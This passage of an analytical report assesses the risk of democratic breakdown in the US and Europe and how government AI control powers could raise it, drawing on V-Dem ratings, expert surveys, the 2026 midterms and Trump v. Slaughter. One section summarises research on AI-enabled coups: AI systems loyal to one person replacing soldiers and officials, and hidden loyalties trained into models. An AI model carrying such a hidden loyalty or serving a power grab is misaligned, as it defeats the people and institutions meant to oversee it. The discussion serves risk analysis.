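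### Poland: a change of government without a full recovery

Poland's democracy declined after the Law and Justice party (PiS) won power in 2015. A law passed in January 2016 let the treasury minister hire and fire the heads of public radio and television without independent oversight. PiS also rejected judges the previous government had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal, which decides whether laws are constitutional, and appointed loyalists instead. Poland stopped counting as a liberal democracy in V-Dem's data in 2016, but it never became an autocracy, and PiS lost power after the 2023 election.

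The new prime minister, Donald Tusk, then had to work with institutions that PiS had staffed. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes how the Tribunal blocked efforts to make the public media less political. When Tusk's government passed two bills to overhaul the Tribunal, President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, tried to stop them with his veto and the Tribunal's own authority. PiS's candidate, Karol Nawrocki, won the presidency in June 2025, so the next president was also likely to resist reform.

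Officials loyal to the old government can delay a reforming government for years if it follows every rule, but breaking rules to remove them quickly weakens the respect for law that the reformers want to restore. At the end of 2025 V-Dem found that Polish democracy was improving but still rated the country an electoral democracy, nine years after it lost liberal status.

Any dataset of breakdowns would count Poland as a democracy that survived, but a leader who had captured its highest constitutional court could have used AI controls for years with little fear of being overruled. Even after the election, a company challenging an order on constitutional grounds might have faced the same judges.

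### South Korea: a breakdown averted within hours

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Members of the National Assembly got into the parliament building and voted within hours to end it, and Yoon backed down. The Assembly later impeached him, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. V-Dem rated South Korea a liberal democracy at the end of that year.

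South Korea had also survived an earlier decline, from 2008 to 2016. Courts helped stop the backsliding both times, which fits the finding by Boese and colleagues that strong courts protect democracies at every step. The Assembly's vote fits their results less well, since they found no clear benefit from strong legislatures. Perhaps a legislature can respond well to an open emergency but does little against a leader who moves slowly and whose party controls it.

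Yoon announced martial law on television, so legislators, soldiers and citizens all knew that night what was at stake. Orbán and PiS never gave their opponents such a clear moment to act. South Korea's success is therefore good evidence that a rich democracy can defeat a sudden power grab, but weak evidence that it could stop a gradual one.

### How quickly democracies recover, and for how long

Many declines are later reversed. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found that a substantial improvement began within five years of the end of a decline in 48 percent of all cases since 1900, and in 70 percent of those in the last 30 years. In the published version (2025), the figures are 52 and 73 percent.

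These rates make democracy look more resilient than it is, because they include autocracies that became harsher and then eased off. Of the 68 reversals between 1900 and 2022 that brought a country back to roughly its earlier level, 36 began and ended in autocracy, according to Bianchi and colleagues. The V-Dem Institute gives a more useful figure, which is that since 1994, 54 percent of democracies that broke down have become democracies again through such a reversal.

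Democracies that recover from backsliding usually break down first. Of the 44 reversals that Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues found in countries that began as democracies, 39 included a period of autocracy. The average reversal came about five years after the decline began. That average leaves out slow recoveries, because democratization after more than five years of stable autocracy doesn't count as a reversal. A designer shouldn't assume that a new autocracy will typically end within five years.

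Bianchi and colleagues also doubt that the recoveries last. They found that before 1994, about 82 percent of countries that returned to democracy after a period of autocracy kept their regained level for five years, but only about 10 percent have done so since. The only two recent successes, Mali and Malawi, had both stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

The contrast is probably exaggerated. Five of the 21 recoveries since 1994 ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to know whether they would last. Without them, two of 16 succeeded, which is still low. The test is also strict. A country fails if its score drops by more than 0.05, half the fall needed for a V-Dem episode, and it could fail while remaining a democracy. The cases also exclude Poland and South Korea, because neither became an autocracy, so the results are a weak guide to recovery in rich countries.

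Bianchi and colleagues' explanation may apply more widely than their numbers. They point to the loyalists left in office and to the incentives of new leaders, who often find the powers they inherit useful. Zambia's Hakainde Hichilema, whom Lungu's government had imprisoned, promised to restore democracy when he won in 2021. His government first decriminalized criticism of the president but later obstructed opposition parties and introduced an intrusive cybercrime law.

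A new government would face the same temptation with AI controls. After replacing a leader who had ruled without checks, it might stop the worst abuses but keep any powers that leader had added, especially if it was weak and afraid of losing office.

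## What current measures say about the United States and Europe

A democracy that has begun to decline is more likely to break down than its wealth and age suggest. Recent ratings show a steep decline in the United States in 2025 and milder declines in several European countries. They show less clearly whether the American decline has stopped.

### The American scores

The United States scored 0.75 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index at the end of 2024 and 0.57 a year later. Its rank fell from 20th to 51st among 179 countries. V-Dem puts the likely range for the new score at 0.51 to 0.62, so the fall is large even at the top of that range. Only 36 of about 25,000 country-years since 1789 had a larger fall. Nord and colleagues count six larger falls since 2000, five from military coups and one from a seizure of power by Tunisia's president.

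The score fell more slowly in Donald Trump's first term, from 0.85 to 0.73 over four years, and had recovered only to 0.79 by 2023. The table shows which parts of the index have fallen since then. Its earlier scores are from 2023 or 2024.

| Part of the index | Earlier score | 2025 | How long since it was this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by the legislature | 0.86 | 0.61 | Over 100 years |
| Checks by the courts | 0.90 | 0.84 | Since 1900 |
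| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 | Since the late 1960s |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 | Since the 1940s |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 | – |
| Clean elections | Almost no change | Almost no change | – |

Checks by the legislature fell most. Nord and colleagues put the loss at one-third, though it is 29 percent by their published scores. They blame a Republican-controlled Congress for giving up much of its power over spending and oversight. On a scale from 0 to 4, experts' ratings fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025 for whether the legislature investigates the executive, and from 3.2 to 1.4 for oversight by other official bodies.

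Some of the evidence needs little interpretation. The Trump administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved, and Trump fired inspectors general, the government's internal auditors, at at least 17 agencies. He signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters.

The 2025 election figures mostly repeat experts' ratings of the 2024 vote, so the stable score can't show whether conditions for a fair election had changed by the end of 2025.

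### How firm is the loss of liberal status?

In V-Dem's data, the United States fell from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, but this change of category is less certain than the fall in its score. The country is in the grey zone just below the line between the two categories, so it may still belong in the higher one. V-Dem's steering committee endorses the main indices but not the four regime categories, which a smaller group of researchers created.

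Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticize the categories in a commentary printed with the report. They call the cut-offs arbitrary and say the report overstates some of its conclusions, such as those about the extent of the global decline. But they accept the American figures and call them the "big story" of the year. In 175 of the 179 countries, the liberal index showed no statistically clear change.

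Canada and the United Kingdom are also electoral democracies in the 2026 classification, in the same grey zone as the United States. They were probably in that position before 2025. The share of people in Western Europe and North America living in liberal democracies fell from 82 to 42 percent in 2025, and the population of the United States alone is large enough to account for the drop.

Treisman's count, which ended in 2020, supports the claim that no democracy as rich and old as the United States had ever lost liberal status. But in V-Dem's recalculated data, Britain and Canada may have lost it before the United States did.

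Britain and Canada look like borderline cases, however. On the Liberal Democracy Index's "liberal component", which covers what the electoral index leaves out, Canada scores 0.87, Britain 0.90 and the United States 0.75. No other rich, old democracy has had a one-year fall as large as the American one since 2000. An analyst counting losses of liberal status should record how far each country fell as well as whether it crossed the threshold.

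### Milder declines in Europe

The table compares the United States with Britain and the six EU democracies that V-Dem finds in decline. Nord and colleagues give exact sizes only for the largest declines, so we know only an upper limit for the rest.

| Country | First year of decline | Fall in Liberal Democracy Index | Score in 2025 | Liberal component in 2025 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
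| United States | 2024 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.75 | Congress no longer checks the president |
| Romania | 2021 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.75 | Pressure on the opposition, media and civil society |
| Greece | 2020 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.74 | Weaker rule of law, attacks on media freedom |
| Slovakia | 2023 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.76 | Political control of courts, police and broadcasters |
| Croatia | 2013 | 0.20 at most | 0.59 | 0.87 | Less predictable enforcement of laws |
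| Slovenia | 2023 | Under 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.85 | Government censorship of the media |
| Italy | 2022 | Under 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.87 | Media bias and self-censorship |
| United Kingdom | 2021 | Under 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.90 | Less freedom of expression and of the media |

For AI controls, the liberal component matters more than the overall score. In Britain, Italy, Slovenia and Croatia it is still 0.85 or higher, and the decline in Britain and Italy is mostly in speech and the media. Courts and legislators there could probably still stop a minister who misused a shutdown power. That would be harder in Greece, Slovakia and Romania, which score about the same as the United States.

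Slovakia's decline most resembles the early stages of an incumbent takeover. In 2024 Prime Minister Robert Fico's government took direct control of law enforcement and closed the Special Prosecutor's Office. Nord and colleagues say it also effectively took over the judiciary and public broadcasters. Greece lost its liberal status almost as soon as its decline began, but the decline seems to have paused for the past two years.

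Romania is harder to judge. Its Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election over accusations of Russian interference, and the country held a new election in 2025. The annulment could count as damage to democracy or as a defense of it. Romania's score rose slightly after the new vote.

None of the seven is about to fall below V-Dem's 0.5 line for democracy on the Electoral Democracy Index. Romania is closest at 0.60. The other six, including the United States at 0.74, score between 0.69 and 0.77. Portugal, Cyprus and Bulgaria may soon join the list, because each has gone at least three-quarters of the way to V-Dem's threshold for a decline.

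Worldwide, the number of liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, though measurement error means the current number could be from 22 to 41. A net loss of 14 over roughly 600 country-years is about 2.3 percent a year, and the gross rate must be higher because some countries became liberal democracies during that period. The figure includes poorer and younger democracies, so it probably overstates the risk for rich, old ones. It is also far above any plausible rate of breakdown in those countries.

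### What American political scientists report

V-Dem publishes one score a year, which can't show when within the year a country changed. Bright Line Watch, a project that has surveyed political scientists at American universities since 2017, collects ratings more often. *A Partial Democratic Rebound* (Bright Line Watch, 2026) gives experts' average ratings of US democracy on a scale from 0 to 100.

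| Survey | Average expert rating |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 67 |
| February 2025 | 55 |
| April 2025 | 53 |
| September 2025 | 54 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 58 |
| February–March 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 60 |

The surveys suggest a sudden drop in the United States followed by a partial recovery. Almost the whole drop happened within three months of Trump's return to office. This is a reason not to extend V-Dem's two latest scores in a straight line, which would put the United States below 0.5 on the electoral index by the end of 2028. Freedom House's rating for the United States also fell in 2025, according to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026).

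The recovery is uncertain. During the winter survey, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without approval from Congress. Experts who answered before the raid rated US democracy 60 on average, and those who answered afterwards rated it 56. The rise from 57 to 60 by July is no bigger than the drop after that single event.

Experts' view of the courts has improved more clearly. The share who said the judiciary could effectively limit the executive rose from 18 percent in September 2025 to 32 percent in early 2026, around the time the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs. But most experts still didn't think it could. In January 2026 the immigration enforcement agency ICE disobeyed 96 court orders in Minnesota alone, according to the district's chief judge. Nine in ten experts also saw the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which let presidents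 dismiss the leaders of independent agencies, as a threat to democracy.

The same experts rate Canada at 88 and Britain at 83, which supports treating those two as near misses. They place the United States closest to Poland (63) and Mexico (60). They give 47 to a hypothetical "illiberal democracy" with partly compromised courts and tilted elections, and 93 to a hypothetical strong democracy.

V-Dem and Bright Line Watch both rely on political scientists, who read the same news and may share the same fears, so their agreement is only partly independent confirmation. Little and Meng's worry about experts becoming stricter applies especially to Americans rating their own country. But standards would have to change very suddenly to explain a 12-point fall in three months, and the dismissals, court orders and redirected funds are documented.

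### Reading the forecasts for 2032

In July 2026 Bright Line Watch asked 568 experts which of four descriptions best fits the United States now, and how likely each is to fit in 2032.

| Description | Experts choosing it for 2026 | Average probability for 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair elections, strong checks on those in power | 3% | 24% |
| Fair elections, only moderate checks | 55% | 41% |
| Unfair elections, weak checks | 41% | 27% |
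| Leaders can't be voted out and face no real checks | 1% | 8% |

The last two probabilities add up to a 35 percent chance that the United States will fit one of those two descriptions in 2032. About 42 percent of the experts think it already does, so much of the 35 percent is their estimate that it will stay that way. The figure also leaves out any failure that the country recovers from before 2032. For both reasons, it differs from the chance of a new failure by 2032.

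Suppose the experts who already see unfair elections think there is a 60 percent chance that elections will be the same or worse in 2032. For the average across all experts to be 35 percent, the others must put the risk at about 17 percent, or 3 percent a year. If the first group's figure is 75 percent instead, the others' figure is about 6 percent, or 1 percent a year. The group figures are invented, but both annual rates are far below the 7 percent a reader would get by treating the 35 percent as new failures.

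"Unfair elections, weak checks" is also a broader category than V-Dem's electoral autocracy. Two-fifths of Bright Line Watch's experts say it describes the United States today, though the country is still well inside the democratic range in V-Dem's data. Forecasting that a country will fit this category is therefore different from forecasting breakdown as V-Dem measures it.

The experts also tend to be too pessimistic. When Bright Line Watch compared their past forecasts with what happened, bad events had occurred less often than the experts expected, so it now publishes corrected versions of some forecasts. The correction is based on forecasts of specific events with clear deadlines, and nobody knows whether it is the right size for a judgment about the whole political system six years ahead. Still, the experts' record is a reason to think 27 and 8 percent are more likely too high than too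 low.

Much of the experts' uncertainty is about who will win the 2028 presidential election. They expect American democracy to rate 49 in 2032 if a Republican endorsed by Trump wins, 67 if another Republican wins and 72 if a Democrat does. If they are right, the risk is concentrated around changes of leader, so a constant annual hazard describes it poorly.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction platform, give a 45 percent chance that in 2027 or 2028 Trump or another official will tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order. The corrected expert forecast and the forecasts of three AI systems range from 11 to 24 percent. Even the lowest of these estimates is far from negligible, which is especially relevant to AI controls because an AI company that won its appeal against a shutdown order would depend on the government obeying the court.

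### The 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first national elections in the United States since the decline began. The day before the vote, CIVICUS's *USA* (2026), an article from a global alliance of civil society groups, described unfair conditions. A weakened Voting Rights Act had allowed aggressive gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favor one party. Election officials faced threats, and the federal government had collected voter data, tried to restrict postal voting, and invited no international observers.

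The specialists in *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere* (Rakich, 2026) thought federal agents might disrupt voting but doubted that anyone would overturn a result. In July, Bright Line Watch's experts and forecasters had considered it extremely unlikely that anyone would block the certification of a result over claims of fraud or foreign interference.

The president's party then lost heavily (Kamarck and Galston 2026, *How Democrats won big, and why 2028 remains an open question*). Langfitt (2026) reports in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* that political scientists called democracy itself one of the winners while some races were still undecided. The Center for American Progress (2026) also concluded, in *The Midterm Election Strengthened Democracy and Showed the Limits of Subversion Tactics*, that attempts to subvert the election failed. The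 Center is a left-leaning advocacy group, so it had reason to welcome the result.

In September, the political scientist Frances Lee wrote that the coming elections would follow the normal pattern of American midterms, and called this "falsifiable optimism". In an interview after the elections, *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026), she said she had been "too cautious". Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century, and the ruling party couldn't use gerrymandering to protect itself from defeat.

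Most voters on the losing side also trusted the count of their own ballots. *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 81 percent of Republican voters were confident that officials had counted their vote accurately, as were nearly all Democratic voters. People usually trust local counts more than the national one, so the figure may overstate how much Republicans accepted the overall result. It still suggests a calmer reaction than in 2020, when Republicans' confidence in the national count fell from 58 to 30 percent within a month.

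The midterm defeat of the president's party is some evidence that American elections are fair, but a ruling party can also lose an unfair vote, as the recent Hungarian election showed. Suppose that before the midterms someone saw a 42 percent chance that American elections were already unfair, matching the share of experts who thought so. Suppose also that an unpopular president's party would lose heavily 90 percent of the time in fair elections and 50 percent of the time in unfair ones. The defeat should then lower that person's estimate from 42 percent to about 29 percent. The two rates are guesses, but under most reasonable choices the estimate would fall meaningfully and still leave the person far from certain that elections are fair.

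The midterms also didn't change who is president, so Trump keeps all his executive powers, which would include any AI controls. The 2028 presidential election could transfer those powers, and his allies will have more to lose then than in the midterms.

V-Dem's next scores will describe each country on December 31, 2026, so they will include new ratings of the midterm elections but not the work of the Congress that takes office in January 2027. A continued low score for legislative checks in that release therefore wouldn't show that the midterms had failed to restore those checks.

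### Older forecasts against the record

Treisman's models estimate the yearly risk of a US democratic breakdown at about 1 in 1,400 using V-Dem's data and 1 in 2,500 using Polity's. As the model predicted, V-Dem's data showed no breakdown by the end of 2025.

That success is very weak evidence of a low risk. A country with an annual risk of 1 in 1,400 would have a 99.5 percent chance of surviving the seven years from 2019 to 2025, compared with 93 percent for a country with an annual risk of 1 in 100. Survival over those years therefore favors the lower risk by a ratio of only 1.07 to 1. Even several more decades of survival would not clearly distinguish between the two.

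The Polity forecast has a worse record if we accept Polity's scores, which put the United States below the line for democracy in 2020 and again from January 2025. The forecast gave such a drop a yearly probability of 1 in 2,500, so two within six years should almost never happen. Either the forecast was much too low or the scoring has changed. Given the doubts about both scores, this is a stronger argument against Polity's recent coding than against the model.

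The loss of liberal status is a more serious forecasting error for anyone who expected a democracy's wealth and age to protect its courts and legislature as well as its elections. Treisman's record had no such loss in a democracy as rich and old as the United States, which then lost the status within one year of a new presidency.

Forecasts have also been too pessimistic. Metaculus forecasters expected experts to rate US democracy at 50 by the end of 2025, and an AI forecasting system expected 52. The experts surveyed just before the Maduro raid rated it at 60.

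### How much to revise the estimates

Some scholars think 2025 should change the estimates a great deal. Steven Levitsky, a political scientist at Harvard, says the United States now has some form of authoritarian government. He and Lucan Way developed the idea of competitive authoritarianism, in which elections continue but the ruling party abuses the state to tilt them. They argue that a leader can purge the civil service and then use it against opponents without cancelling an election. A model based on a country's income and the age of its democracy would give little warning of this, as would one that detects a breakdown only after election scores fall.

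Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director and the editor of its report, counts 105 declines in democracy worldwide, in 75 countries, over the past 25 years. He considers the current wave worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and size. If he is right, the calm decades after 1950 are a poor guide to the present.

The speed of the American decline is the most striking evidence for this side. Nord and colleagues calculate that a fall of the same size took Viktor Orbán more than four years in Hungary, Aleksandar Vučić eight in Serbia, and Narendra Modi and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan about a decade each in India and Türkiye. But they chose those leaders as prominent examples of democratic decline, and all four countries became autocracies. A comparison with countries that fell quickly and then recovered would be less alarming. The larger one-year falls since 2000 are no better a guide, because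 nearly all were coups.

The evidence for a small revision comes mainly from elections. Little and Meng look at whether ruling parties still lose elections, and by that test the heavy Republican defeat in November 2026 is a good sign. Nord and colleagues themselves report that countries that reverse a decline usually do so around the end of the first electoral cycle.

The weakening of legislative checks, the largest part of the American fall, may also be easy to reverse. The checks weakened because Republicans in Congress chose not to use them, and a Congress with more Democrats would have strong reason to investigate the president. But a friendly Congress can't fully explain the fall, because many earlier presidents had one and no president in the past hundred years had a score this low.

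Even Przeworski and Treisman, whose historical work is the main source of reassurance, don't treat the low historical rate as enough to judge the risk in the United States today.

The evidence supports a different revision for each event. The rate of outright breakdown among healthy rich democracies no longer fits the United States. A better starting point is the chance that a rich democracy already in decline will break down, which is roughly 10 to 40 percent. A competitive midterm with a widely trusted count supports an estimate in the lower half of that range. Romania, Greece and Slovakia also belong among the declining democracies, while Britain and Italy are closer to the healthy rate because their courts and legislatures still work well.

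The United States has already partly lost effective checks on its president. A new AI control regime would start under a president whom Congress has barely restrained and whose agencies have disobeyed courts, so its designers would have to consider how soon the checks will recover as well as how likely they are to fail.

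## How AI control powers could change the odds

Historical rates of breakdown come from states that ruled through people. Their leaders needed soldiers to hold buildings, officials to carry out orders and workers to pay taxes, and none could switch off AI systems that the rest of society relied on. A government that holds AI controls in the 2030s or 2040s may differ on all these points. If the differences make a takeover easier or more tempting, analysts should multiply the historical rate by a factor greater than one.

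### When orders no longer need people

A leader who seizes power illegally needs many people to cooperate, and sometimes they refuse. South Korean President Yoon's martial law collapsed in 2024 partly because soldiers sent to parliament were reluctant to use force against legislators. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of people who might refuse. Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, discussed the argument in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

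The paper describes several ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could fill the army, police and civil service with AI systems that obey one person. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the military later adopts. A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade faster than anyone else can respond. Inspectors with access to model weights might find a hidden loyalty, but under a bad government they might insert one themselves.

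Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the case rests on reasoning about what AI could do. Software can't occupy a building, so soldiers' refusal would still matter until armies had bought large numbers of autonomous weapons. Developers can train models to refuse unlawful orders, and an army that buys from several companies is harder to capture through one of them. The plotters would also take a risk by depending on AI systems that they couldn't easily have people check.

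Coups probably account for little of the risk of breakdown in rich, old democracies. If they make up a fifth of that risk and AI triples their part, the total rises by 40 percent, though the fifth and the tripling are both guesses. The increase would be larger if AI also replaced the civil servants who delay or refuse an elected leader's unlawful orders. In a country where the main danger comes from incumbents, AI seems more likely to be used this way than in a coup.

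### A more valuable office

Svolik linked natural resources and presidential constitutions to takeovers by incumbents, perhaps because oil makes an office more worth keeping and a strong presidency gives its holder more ways to keep it. AI controls could also make an office both more valuable and easier to keep. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that if the White House vets models before release, it can block AI companies' revenue. An administration could then extract concessions that begin as safety measures and later restrict speech.

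The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how, before an election, the government could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to the best models and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. The government could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Neither is publicly known to have happened.

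The closest thing to a measured effect is Treisman's ratio of 1.6 for takeovers under presidential constitutions. That ratio is statistically unclear and reflects much more than who controls one technology, but it gives a rough idea of how much a stronger executive might matter.

The best reply is that a president can't simply take such powers. According to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, courts would immediately block any compulsory permit system for AI models that wasn't authorized by statute. But events in the summer of 2026 suggest that an administration can get much of the effect of a permit system without creating one.

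### What the US government did in the summer of 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which AI developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners". The government would also help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones qualify.

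The order's stated aims are to promote innovation, protect computer systems from attack and keep American technology from being stolen. One clause rules out using its section on AI models to create compulsory licensing. But the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

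Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government didn't make the letter public. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

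Officials did explain themselves to reporters. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that two days after Fable's release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns that users could get around its safeguards. The administration had asked Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, for feedback. Senior officials then spent a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

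David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw and that the controls were meant to make it do so, according to the ANI news agency's report *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026). A senior official attributed the controls to the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

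The Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access to Fable returned by July 1, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick also said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, a term that could cover much more than hacking.

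OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in early July. The administration says it finished the voluntary framework on August 1 but has not released it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on September 1 to obtain it. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the government had not disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis or the companies taking part.

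### Does this amount to licensing?

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two count as one opinion. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

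The label fits in one important way, since a developer that watched Anthropic lose its best product overnight has good reason to wait for approval. But it makes the arrangement sound better than it is, because a licensing law would normally have published standards and a route of appeal, and outsiders can find neither here. The legal basis for the June letter is doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls export rules a strained fit, partly because Trump's own Commerce Department had cancelled the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

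Anthropic complied the same day, and the controls ended in less than three weeks, before the courts had to settle the matter. A company that will also need the government's goodwill for its next release may prefer a quick deal to a lawsuit it would probably win.

The government can do only so much this way. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. Open-weight models will be even harder to restrict because anyone can download and run them. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

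Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over whether to label the company a supply-chain risk. Without published reasons, nobody outside the government can tell how much that dispute, rather than security, drove the June decision.

A president can gain considerable power over AI releases before Congress creates any control regime. A statute might increase that power by supplying inspectors and shutdown systems, or limit it by requiring published reasons and quick judicial review. Anthropic and Conner both want Congress to create a power to block dangerous models, with limits of this kind. A well-drafted regime therefore adds less to the hazard than it would if the president otherwise had no power over AI.

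### Trump v. Slaughter and the independent regulator

*Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 29, 2026, largely prevents designers of AI controls from keeping powers away from the president by giving them to an independent commission. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose five commissioners serve seven-year terms. By law, a president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 2025 Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, and told them only that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

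The Court ruled 6–3 that the law's limit on dismissal was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officers who use that power act on the president's behalf. He argued that voters can hold the president responsible for those officers only if the president can remove them. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners.

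An AI regulator would almost certainly fall under the new rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, which includes writing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing in federal court. Licensing a model or ordering a company to shut one down is the same kind of act.

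The Federal Reserve may be an exception. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Roberts named it and the federal courts as offices that might not hold executive power. The same day, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. The Congressional Research Service thinks that ruling upheld the governors' legal protection, while Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrow ruling that the administration hadn't let Cook argue her case. Either way, the exception draws on a central banking tradition that dates to the early republic, and a new AI agency would have no such history.

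Congress could still split the powers among several agencies, or require a quorum or a supermajority of commissioners before an agency acts. A supermajority rule could prevent an agency from shutting down an AI system without the consent of a commissioner from the opposition party. But the president could fire that commissioner. If the law also required a quorum that included the opposition's members, firing them would leave the agency unable to act. This would prevent abuse, but it would also disable the controls on dangerous AI, so a president who disliked regulation could end it by firing those commissioners.

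The majority's argument is strong while elections are fair, because a regulator that answers to nobody is also dangerous. It is much weaker in the situation that matters here, when the president has escaped other checks and may be tilting the next election. The Court also left open whether lower-ranking officers keep their protection, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may affect civil servants. It would be unwise to assume that the head of an AI agency or its inspectors could refuse an improper order and keep their jobs.

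Many of the proposed laws never relied on officials being independent of the president. The Kill Switch Act, for example, gives its powers to a cabinet secretary, whom the president could always dismiss. *Slaughter* leaves that risk unchanged, but it rules out the obvious fix of giving the powers to an official the president can't dismiss at will.

### If governments need fewer workers

High income is one of the better predictors of democratic survival, and AI could weaken whatever causes that link. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, the notes to another interview with Davidson, gives one explanation. Industrial countries needed educated, informed citizens to use new technology and stay competitive, which gave those citizens power over their rulers. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work, could reverse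 this. A government funded by taxes from a few AI companies would have less to fear from a strike, a tax revolt or the emigration of its professionals.

Oil states offer a partial comparison, because oil wealth may not support democracy the way wealth produced by workers does. A rich country that earned most of its income from data centers might belong in the same group.

Treisman's Polity model gives a rough estimate of how much the hazard of breakdown would rise if income protected democracies less. In it, a democracy with an income of $55,000 per head, about the US level in his data, has 35 percent of the hazard of an otherwise identical one at $10,000. If income above $10,000 stopped protecting democracy, the richer country's hazard would be about 2.9 times as high. If income above that level lost half its effect on the model's logarithmic scale, the hazard would be 1.7 times as high.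 Brownlee and Miao's steeper estimates would imply a bigger increase.

Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one since, which is a good reason for caution about assuming that a new source of revenue would weaken democracy. Elected leaders also depend on votes, and citizens who lose their jobs can still vote. Some of Treisman's results suggest that high income is only a sign of capable government and long democratic habits. If so, a change in where the money comes from might do little harm for decades.

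### Job losses in a growing economy

AI could also put many people out of work quickly, and economic crises are the most consistent predictor of breakdown. But the models measure growth in total income, which might rise even as AI destroys jobs. If AI added five percentage points to yearly growth, the hazard estimated by Treisman's Polity model would fall by about a third, no matter how many people had lost their jobs. That estimate offers little reassurance, because the model's data include almost no booms with mass unemployment.

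If AI raised American inequality by another ten points on the Gini scale and the relationship in Rau and Stokes's data held, the chance that elected leaders are eroding democracy in a given year would rise from 8.4 to about 15 percent. Erosion here means the weakening of checks, though, and Treisman found no such link between inequality and outright breakdown.

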